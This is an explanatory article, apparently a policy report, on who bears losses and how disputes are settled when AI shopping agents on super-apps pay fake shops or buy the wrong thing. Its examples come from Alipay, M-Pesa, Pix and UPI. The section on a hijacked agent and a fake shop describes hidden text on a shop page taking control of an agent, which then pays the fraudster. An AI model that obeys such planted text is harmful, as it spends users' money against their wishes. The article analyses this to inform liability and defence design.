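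The directive nevertheless gives very little help with lost money, because it doesn't cover purely financial loss. It covers death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use for work. If planted text made an agent pay a fake shop and also delete the user's family photographs, the user might have a claim for the photographs but not for the payment.

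To recover the money, the user would have to rely on other law, such as a contract with the developer or a negligence claim. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2026), English law will usually treat an AI system's errors as poor performance rather than fraud, but a promise of neutral or optimal choices may be misleading if commercial incentives influence those choices. A developer that advertises an agent as always finding the best deal therefore takes on more risk than one that makes no such promise.

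Consumer regulators will also find it difficult to test an AI product for defects and to show that a defect caused the harm, according to a paper that ThePrint describes. The same page can mislead an agent one day and not the next, so an investigator who repeats the purchase may find nothing wrong.

The developer may also be in another country, and a user in Jakarta who loses 500 yuan is unlikely to sue a developer in California. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026) notes that the regulatory frameworks under discussion are all national, and that companies are building much of the infrastructure for autonomous payments outside payment regulation.

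### A hijacked agent and a fake shop

Fake shops already appear in AI assistants' answers. The British shoe brand Russell & Bromley lost its standalone website after going into administration in January 2026, and fraudsters set up copies of the site to defraud its customers. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* reports that in June a scam-checking service found ChatGPT including some of these copies in its answers to shopping questions. Those users still had to decide whether to pay, but an agent with access to a wallet might have paid on their behalf.

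Suppose a user asks such an agent to buy running shoes for under 600 yuan. A fake shop has got into the super-app as a mini-program, and hidden text on its page takes control of the agent. The agent pays the shop 500 yuan. No shoes arrive, and the shop's owner empties the receiving account and disappears.

Separate companies run the agent, the super-app and the wallet. Two customers had reported the shop to the host a week earlier, but the host left it open. The wallet's payment provider carried out every required check and has refunded the user. The three methods would then divide the loss as follows:

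| Method | Who bears the 500 yuan | Evidence needed | If nobody had reported the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, with the payment provider first | The payment provider | The payment record and proof that the shop was fake | The payment provider |
| Breach of a listed duty to remove reported fraud | The host | The two reports, and the times of the reports and the payment | The payment provider, because nobody breached the duty |
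| Control over the step that failed | The developer and the host, in shares | A copy of the page, the agent's log, and the host's records on the shop | Mainly the developer, and perhaps the host if it admitted the shop carelessly |

Of the three rules, only the control rule requires knowing what the agent read. It is also the only one that makes the developer pay, although a legislator could change that by adding a listed duty to test agents against planted text.

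A control rule also needs a way to set the shares. One option is to compare the chance that each company would have stopped the payment if it had done its job. The host would certainly have stopped it by closing the shop. If a reasonable defence by the developer against planted text stops 60 per cent of such attacks, the host's share is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.6), or 62.5 per cent. Of the 500 yuan lost, the host would pay 312.50 yuan and the developer 187.50 yuan.

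Experts could easily disagree about the 60 per cent. If the right figure were 90 per cent, the developer would owe about 237 yuan, which is 49 yuan more and not worth paying an expert to argue over. But if there were 1,000 such payments in a month, the companies could investigate a random 50 and apply the average split to the whole 500,000 yuan. Each company would still have a reason to fix its own weaknesses, and the investigation would cost a twentieth as much as investigating every payment.

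Existing laws would lead to quite different results. Singapore's framework would probably not apply. Under the new European rule, once in force, the host would owe the provider 500 yuan because of the two reports. Under Article 38, the Chinese host could owe the user the same amount even if the provider had refused a refund. The user would get nothing under the European product directive, because the loss is purely financial.

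A fixed order looks unfair to the payment provider here, since it couldn't see the hidden text, but the provider can choose which agents it connects to. It could require each developer to repay losses caused by planted text, and ask small developers for a deposit or proof of insurance. A simple rule for users, combined with contracts between companies, might achieve much the same result as a control rule at a lower cost. This depends on bargaining power, since a small wallet company probably couldn't get the developer of a very popular agent to agree.

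The receiving bank would also have controlled part of the failure if it had opened the account without checking the owner, or ignored a series of payments that left the account within minutes of arriving. Under an equal split like Britain's, it would pay 250 yuan without anyone having to prove that it had done either.

### When one group owns the agent, the marketplace and the wallet

In a super-app, the same group may run all three services, as Tencent does with WeChat. Alibaba comes close, though its affiliate, Ant, owns the wallet.

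Dividing the loss matters much less when one group owns both businesses. If Tencent's wallet business refunds 500 yuan and its mini-program business repays the wallet, Tencent as a whole is still 500 yuan poorer. Tencent also holds nearly all the evidence and can fix whichever part failed. These are strong reasons to hold it responsible as a single company. The division matters more between Alibaba and Ant because they have different shareholders.

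Rules written for separate companies can work badly when those companies belong to the same group. The European rule relies on the payment provider to seek its money back from the platform. A wallet company has little reason to make that claim against a sister company, so people outside the group might never learn that the host had ignored reports. A group could also tell the user, perhaps accurately in each case, that the wallet had worked correctly, the marketplace was only an intermediary and the agent came with no guarantee, leaving the user with the 500 yuan loss.

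A better rule would let the user claim from any company in the group unless the group could show that the failure happened outside it. For example, the group could show that the mistake was made by another company's agent that the user had installed. The group would also have to keep the agent's log and the reports about the shop, and a court could assume that any missing record would have counted against the group. Otherwise, the group would have good reason to keep poor records, because only it would hold the evidence of its own mistakes.

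## Refunds and disputes

Getting money back and deciding who is right are separate problems. A bank can freeze the money from a suspicious payment before anyone works out what happened. A user can prove that a payment was fraudulent and still recover nothing, because the fraudster has already emptied the account. Some schemes that look like general refund systems handle only one of the two problems.

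### Escrow

A payment is easiest to refund before the seller has received it. Alibaba founded Alipay in December 2004, 19 months after opening its marketplace Taobao, because Chinese shoppers were nervous about buying from strangers online. Alipay began as an escrow service, which held the buyer's money and released it to the seller when the buyer confirmed that the goods had arrived, or ten days after shipment if the buyer did nothing (TechNode, 2014). MIT Technology Review's *Business Impact* describes escrow as the main difference between Alipay and PayPal.

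The ten-day limit protects sellers from buyers who keep the goods and never confirm. Some newer designs lack such a limit. *SoK* (2026), a study of payment systems for decentralised AI agents, describes tasks where only one evaluator can accept the finished work. If that evaluator never responds, the worker may never get paid.

However, the limit means that a buyer who does nothing eventually loses the protection. This is a bigger risk with an agent, because the user may not know that a parcel is on its way. An agent could also confirm receipt as soon as the courier marks the parcel as delivered, before the user has opened it. Letting only the user confirm early would be safer.

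Escrow works less well for a latte, which the customer drinks within minutes. It also doesn't settle disputes. If the user refuses to confirm receipt of an iced latte and the café insists it made what the agent ordered, Alipay can hold the 18 yuan, but someone still has to decide who gets it.

### Chargebacks and M-Pesa reversals

A card chargeback takes back money that the seller has already received. The cardholder complains to the bank that issued the card. That bank chooses a reason from the card network's list, such as a service that was never provided, and passes the loss back through the seller's bank. If the seller contests the chargeback and the two banks still disagree, the card network decides.

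Visa and Mastercard generally allow 120 days to file a dispute, often counted from the date the buyer expected the goods or service. A chargeback can work even that late because the seller's bank is responsible for the money if the seller disappears. The networks don't seem to publish an overall success rate for disputes.

With M-Pesa, the mobile-money service of the Kenyan phone company Safaricom, the recipient has no such bank. A sender who makes a mistake can request a reversal in the app and give a reason, such as a wrong amount or recipient. In *M-PESA Reversal*, Safaricom promises an update within two hours, during which it contacts the recipient.

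The recipient can refuse a reversal, in which case Safaricom advises the sender to contact them directly or go to the police (People Daily, 2026). One frustrated customer asked what the point of a reversal was. But Safaricom has reason to be cautious, because the sender might have bought something and now want both the goods and the money. The company can pass on the request quickly, but it can't tell from the payment alone who is right.

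According to CGAP's *Safaricom Launches Feature to Stop Erroneous Transfers*, a Safaricom director said in 2015 that most of about 12,000 daily requests succeeded, but gave no exact rate. TechCabal's *Safaricom's big fix* reports that requests have since fallen from 12,000 to 4,000 a day, and credits an improved check that shows the recipient's name before the sender confirms. Both articles use the 12,000 figure, so the fall may have taken up to ten years. This is decent evidence that name checks prevent mistakes, but offers little evidence about their effect on fraud.

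### Brazil's Pix and the speed of recovery

Pix, the payment system run by Brazil's central bank, moves money between bank accounts in seconds. It isn't a super-app, but it shows how hard it is to recover money that moves this fast. Since 2021, Pix has had a Special Return Mechanism (MED, from its Portuguese initials) for fraud and operational errors by banks. According to Itabira Online, the mechanism doesn't cover commercial disagreements or payments sent to the wrong recipient because of the payer's typing mistake.

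In the original version, the victim's bank notified the recipient's bank, which blocked whatever was left in the account and investigated. If the recipient's bank agreed that the payment looked like fraud, the victim's bank had 72 hours to request the money.

Brazil's Special Return Mechanism recovered an average of only 9.3 per cent of the disputed value in 2025, according to Banco Central do Brasil's *Aprimoramentos no Mecanismo Especial de Devolução* (2025). The central bank attributes this to banks being able to block only the first account that received the money, while fraudsters quickly spread it across others. The fast freeze after the GCash theft recovered 80 per cent, but one case doesn't show what victims can normally expect.

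A new version of MED traces the money through the accounts it is later moved to. In the central bank's example, a victim loses 1,000 reais. The first account is empty by the time the bank receives the notice, so the old version would have recovered nothing. The new version finds 200 reais in a second account, nothing in a third and 50 in a fourth. A fifth contains 800, so the bank takes the remaining 750 from it and the victim gets everything back.

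Real cases may go much worse. The receiving banks have up to seven days to investigate, and money that has left the traced accounts stays lost. Jornal de Brasília's *BC esclarece informação sobre Mecanismo Especial de Devolução 2 0* (2026) confirms that all banks had to use the new system from 2 February 2026 and that deeper tracing began on 11 May. In March, the central bank was still working out how to measure the system's effectiveness, according to Banco Central do Brasil's *Fórum Pix* (2026). The bank doesn't seem to have published a recovery rate since tracing began.

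| Method | Where the money is when the user complains | Time limits | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alipay's original escrow | With Alipay | Until the buyer confirms, or ten days after shipment | All of it, if the buyer wins |
| Card chargeback | With the seller, whose bank is responsible for it | Generally 120 days to complain | No overall rate published |
| M-Pesa reversal | In the recipient's account, or already spent | Update within two hours | "A majority" of requests in 2015 |
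| Pix, before tracing | Often spread over several accounts | 72 hours to request the money after the recipient's bank agrees | 9.3% of disputed value in 2025 |

Since October 2025, Pix users have been able to dispute a payment with a button in their banking app instead of calling the bank, according to Banco Central do Brasil's *Relatório de Gestão do Pix 2023-2025* (2026). A recipient's bank that suspects fraud can also block the money for up to 72 hours on its own initiative, according to Banco Central do Brasil's *Guia de implementação dos procedimentos de devolução no Pix*. A user who checks an agent's purchases in a weekly summary may complain days after the money has left the recipient's account. The agent could file a complaint within seconds of detecting fraud, but it won't detect the fraud if it still takes a fake shop for a real one.

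Fast returns also help dishonest payers. A customer can pay a shop by Pix, take the goods, falsely report fraud and get the money back. In September 2026, Brazil extended the time recipients have to contest such returns from 30 to 80 days, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Como é a nova regra do Pix que pode ajudar a inibir golpes* (2026). It makes sense to freeze money quickly on weak evidence, then allow much longer to decide who should keep it.

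### Juries of users

In 2012 Taobao began letting volunteer users decide disputes between buyers and sellers. Jurors read what each side has submitted and vote online. A panel originally had 31 members, so 16 votes settled a case. Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for second-hand goods, has used panels of 17, in which the first side to get nine votes wins.

Sellers have complained that most jurors are buyers and will side with other buyers. Kwan, Yang and Zhang tested this with data from Taobao in *Crowd-Judging on Two-Sided Platforms* (2024). They found that jurors who were sellers were about 10 per cent more likely than jurors who were buyers to vote for the seller. The difference was larger in close cases but almost disappeared as jurors gained experience. In their simulations, this bias changed the outcome of no more than 2 per cent of cases.

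A small bias can matter a lot in a close case. Suppose each of 17 jurors has a 50 per cent chance of voting for the buyer, and a bias raises this to 55 per cent. If they vote independently, the buyer's chance of winning rises from 50 to 66 per cent. The same bias would change almost nothing in a one-sided case, which may be why its overall effect was so small.

### UPI disputes and ombudsmen

India has automated the simplest disputes. Since 2019 its central bank has set deadlines for resolving failed payments. If a UPI payment leaves the customer's account but the shop never receives confirmation, the money must come back within five days, and the customer is owed ₹100 for each further day. In 2020 the central bank told payment operators to set up online systems that handle disputes by fixed rules with as little human involvement as possible, starting with failed payments.

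Computers can handle these cases because they only have to determine whether the payment went through. Disputes between banks can continue to arbitration, for which NPCI issued guidelines in 2024–25. Arbitration decides which bank should bear a loss, and the customer takes little part in it.

Customers who are unhappy with their bank's answer can go to an ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints for free. In India they can do so if the bank hasn't resolved the complaint after 30 days. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service received more than 300,000 new complaints in the year to March 2025 and has recently decided roughly a third of cases in the customer's favour. This suggests that an outside appeal is worth having, though it doesn't mean that firms get a third of all complaints wrong, because customers who accept the firm's answer never reach the ombudsman.

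The British ombudsman considers the law and decides what is fair and reasonable. That would suit a dispute over what a user meant. But financial ombudsmen generally cover financial firms, so they may not be able to hear a complaint against the company that built the agent. If an ombudsman correctly found that the wallet company did nothing wrong, the user could have no one else to complain to.

### The host as judge

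A super-app's host has a financial interest in most disputes it decides. It earns money from sellers through advertising or commissions, but it also needs buyers to return. In an ordinary dispute, the seller usually pays for the refund, so the host can be generous to buyers at the seller's expense.

A dispute over an agent's purchase can reverse this incentive. If the host's own agent bought the wrong thing from an honest seller, the host should pay the refund. A host that has treated buyers well for years may become much stricter when it has to pay, so its record in older disputes would be a poor guide to how it will handle these.

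User juries could help settle disputes, particularly over vague requests. Seventeen ordinary users are probably better placed than a programmer to judge what someone means by "a flight I can cancel". But the host would still control which cases go to the jury, what evidence jurors see and who may serve. An outside appeal would be a useful check on that control.

The host could also publish how often users win disputes with its own agent and how often they win disputes with outside sellers. If users won 60 per cent of disputes with sellers but 20 per cent with the host's agent, a regulator would have good reason to look at a sample of the cases. The gap wouldn't prove bias, because the two sets of cases could be different.

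### What an agent dispute needs on record

Whoever decides the case needs more than a payment receipt. Suppose a user asks an agent for a refundable flight for under $400. The record should contain six things:

| Record | In this example | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| The user's words | "A refundable flight to Bangkok on April 30, under $400" | What the user asked for |
| The limits derived from them | Destination, date, refundable, maximum $400 | Whether the agent understood the request |
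| The options seen | Each fare, with its terms as they appeared at the time | Whether a seller misled the agent |
| The order | The fare, its terms and an order number | Whether the purchase was within the limits |
| The approval | Who approved which details, and when | Whether the user saw the important terms |
| Delivery | A ticket number, or the airline's error message | Whether the airline did its part |

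The first two records are easy to confuse. A wallet that keeps only the limits can show that an order complied with them, but not that the agent wrote them correctly.

Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, propose a way to link an approval to an exact order. Their system calculates a digital fingerprint from details such as the recipient and amount, so changing any of them changes the fingerprint. After the payment, it seals the record and adds any later refund or dispute as a linked supplement. The researchers run ChainIT, which sells such systems, but the idea is sound because it would prevent an airline or agent company from quietly replacing the order a user had approved.

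Records from several companies are also harder to fake than a customer's photographs. Some buyers in China have used AI-generated pictures of damaged goods to claim refunds, and in January 2026 Taobao and its sister site Tmall introduced an AI model to detect such pictures. An airline's ticket record and the wallet's payment record would be much better evidence, although either could still contain mistakes.

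### Transaction closure

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Super-Apps to Agent Economies*, argue that an agent shouldn't be judged only on whether it completes a task. They propose a standard called transaction closure, which applies to the system around the agent, such as a super-app. To meet it, the system must do five things:

1. Record the user's authority and limits in a form that software can check.
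2. Track each purchase through clearly defined states.
3. Link the authorisation, actions, payment, messages and outcome.
4. Support cancellation, refunds, disputes, compensation or a handover to a person.
5. Let an unresolved case move elsewhere without losing its evidence.

The ten states are proposed, held, authorised, committed, fulfilled, cancelled, refunded, disputed, compensated and escalated. A "receipt graph" links them, so someone can follow a purchase from the original request to the refund. The user can also export a dispute file to a merchant, regulator or another agent. The file includes the evidence, the unresolved part of the case and the next safe step.

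These states are more useful if the payment and the booking each have their own, because a payment can be committed when the booking has failed, and a single label for the whole purchase would hide this. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) points out that a refund changes neither what the seller delivered nor what the agent is still allowed to use. For example, an agent could get a refund for a subscription and still have access to it, so the system has to end that access separately.

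He and colleagues also propose ClosureBench, a test that would run the same agent with the same instructions in super-apps, in business software and on the open web. Testers would introduce problems, such as a price rise, a duplicate order or a payment without a booking, and then measure unauthorised actions, failed reversals, refund times, missing receipts and the work left for people.

This position paper makes an argument and doesn't report an experiment. Most of its authors work at a laboratory run jointly by Alibaba and Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, and one works at Alibaba. The laboratory helped fund the work. Alibaba could benefit from the paper's view that mature super-apps are among the clearest places to test these ideas. But the authors also want users to be able to take their evidence to another company, which would weaken a host's control.

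No results from He and colleagues' test seem to have appeared by early December 2026, so one of their predictions, that mature super-apps will cope better with failures than newer agent systems, still seems untested. It is plausible for refunds, where super-apps have years of experience, but less so for withdrawing permission, because switching off password-free payment has been tedious. They accept that a super-app would fail their standard if it did badly on withdrawing permission, handling refunds or exporting receipts.

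### The flight that was paid for but not booked

In one of the paper's invented examples, a user asks an agent to book a refundable flight to Bangkok for under $400 and to cancel it if the airline hasn't confirmed the ticket within ten minutes. The steps below add prices and times to this example.

1. **10:00, proposed.** The agent compares 12 fares and chooses a refundable one for $380.
2. **10:01, held.** The airline reserves a seat.
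3. **10:02, authorised.** The wallet checks the fare and its terms against the user's limits.
4. **10:03, committed.** The payment succeeds, but the airline doesn't issue a ticket.
5. **10:13, cancelled.** The agent checks with the airline, cancels the reservation and asks for a refund.
6. **12:13, refunded.** The user gets $380 back.

The fifth step is the hardest because, if the airline's system shows no ticket, the airline may have failed to issue one or the ticket may be late. An agent that assumes failure could buy a second ticket just before the first one arrives.

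AI models vary a lot in how well they handle missing information. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026), an unrelated test with the same name, gave six models incomplete records and instructions to count missing facts as either false or unknown. A model got credit only if it answered every version of a scenario correctly. On the scenarios where the instructions changed the right answer, scores ranged from 18 per cent for Llama 4 Scout to 99 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick.

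The airline can help by stating whether "no ticket" is final. The agent should reuse the same order number when it retries, so the airline recognises the duplicate. Complicated planning may not add much. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) compares simpler rules with a planner that considers the steps together. The planner saved a fee in only three of 15 types of task, and in one of those it needed an extra action.

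Now suppose that the airline refuses to refund the $380. It is easy to decide who is right, because the wallet can prove the payment and the airline can't produce a ticket. Whether the user gets the money back depends on the payment method:

- With escrow, the airline never received the money, so the wallet can return it.
- With a card, the user can ask for a chargeback because the airline didn't provide the service.
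- With UPI, the automatic five-day rule helps only if confirmation of the payment never reached the airline. If it did, the user has to complain in the ordinary way.
- With Pix, the return mechanism probably doesn't help, because a genuine airline's failure to issue a ticket is a commercial dispute.

A refund may not be enough, either. If the cheapest refundable fare has risen to $450 by the time the $380 comes back, the user has to pay $70 more for the same trip. The list of states usefully separates "refunded" from "compensated", but it has no rule for who should pay the $70. The agent also can't simply buy the new ticket, because it costs more than the user's limit.

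### A valid ticket with the wrong terms

Suppose an agent buys a $350 airline ticket, and the user learns two weeks later, after a change of plans, that it is non-refundable. The payment worked and the airline issued the ticket the agent ordered, so the airline can reasonably keep the money. If the user deserves a refund, it will usually have to come from the agent company or the wallet provider.

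The full record can distinguish several versions of this dispute:

| What the user said | The limits the agent wrote | What happened | Who should probably answer for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Refundable, under $400" | Refundable, under $400 | The agent broke a limit | The agent company, and the wallet if it could have checked the terms |
| "Refundable, under $400" | Under $400 | The agent left out a condition | The agent company |
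| "Refundable, under $400" | Refundable, under $400 | The seller's page falsely called the ticket refundable | The seller |
| "Under $400, but my plans may change" | Under $400, changes allowed | The ticket allows a new date for a fee, but no refund | Open to argument |
| "Under $400" | Under $400 | The agent followed the request | The user |

Signed records, such as AP2's mandates, settle the first version easily, because the order contradicts the limit.

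In the second version, a signature could hurt the user. If the agent left out "refundable" and the user approved the shorter wording without noticing, the signed record makes the agent's mistake look like the user's decision. Only the user's original words reveal the error, so the wallet should keep them with the signed limits, and a judge shouldn't treat the signature as conclusive.

The fourth version is the hardest, because the two sides can disagree even when every record is accurate. The user may have meant "I might not go at all", while the agent understood "I might go on another day". A signature proves that the user approved the words "changes allowed", but not that those words expressed what the user meant.

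If a refundable ticket cost $390, the user saved $40 by getting the non-refundable one for $350. On expected cost alone, the refundable ticket is better if the chance of cancelling is above about 10 per cent, since $40 is roughly a tenth of $390. Someone who bothers to mention that their plans may change probably thinks the chance is higher than that. This suggests that the agent should at least have asked the user, though it doesn't prove what they wanted.

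Courts in many legal systems interpret an unclear standard contract against the company that wrote it. The same approach would be reasonable here, because the agent wrote the limits and could have asked the user to clarify. Users could abuse this rule by making vague requests and later claiming whatever meaning suits them. To deal with this, a judge or a user jury could ask how an ordinary person would have understood the request at the time.

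Preventing the dispute would be better. Before paying, the agent could tell the user, "If you cancel, you will lose the full $350." Most people would find this clearer than "changes allowed", and their answer would be far better evidence of what they meant.

### Privacy and access to a person

A record detailed enough to help settle a dispute can reveal a lot about the user. Someone booking a flight may tell the agent about a funeral, an illness or a job interview. The airline doesn't need any of this to check whether it issued a ticket. As He and colleagues acknowledge, there is no agreed way to make such records useful in a dispute without exposing too much.

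One solution is to divide the record. The airline would see the order, payment and ticket, while the wallet would also see the limits and approval. The full conversation could stay on the user's phone, and the wallet would keep only a digital fingerprint of it. If the user later revealed the relevant conversation, an ombudsman could use the fingerprint to check that it hadn't changed. But a user who lost the phone without a backup would also lose the evidence.

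Companies also have to keep the records until the user can no longer dispute the payment. If a user books a flight six months ahead and has 120 days after the flight to dispute the payment, the company needs the records for about ten months. Keeping every conversation forever would be hard to justify, since most purchases never lead to a dispute.

Automatic decisions will be enough for many small claims. If a host pays 15 yuan for a person to review each claim, and one claim in ten is false, reviewing ten claims costs 150 yuan and prevents one wrong refund. Review is therefore worthwhile only if the average claim is above 150 yuan. It would be cheaper to refund an 18-yuan latte automatically and investigate only users who claim unusually often.

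Automatic refusals are harder to defend because a user whose request was unusual, or whose agent misunderstood a dialect, may have a good case that doesn't fit any of the system's categories. The human support that the Chinese convention requires helps little if the employee can only repeat the system's decision, or if the user has to explain everything again with screenshots. The employee should receive the complete dispute file, with the user's permission, and have the authority to order a refund.
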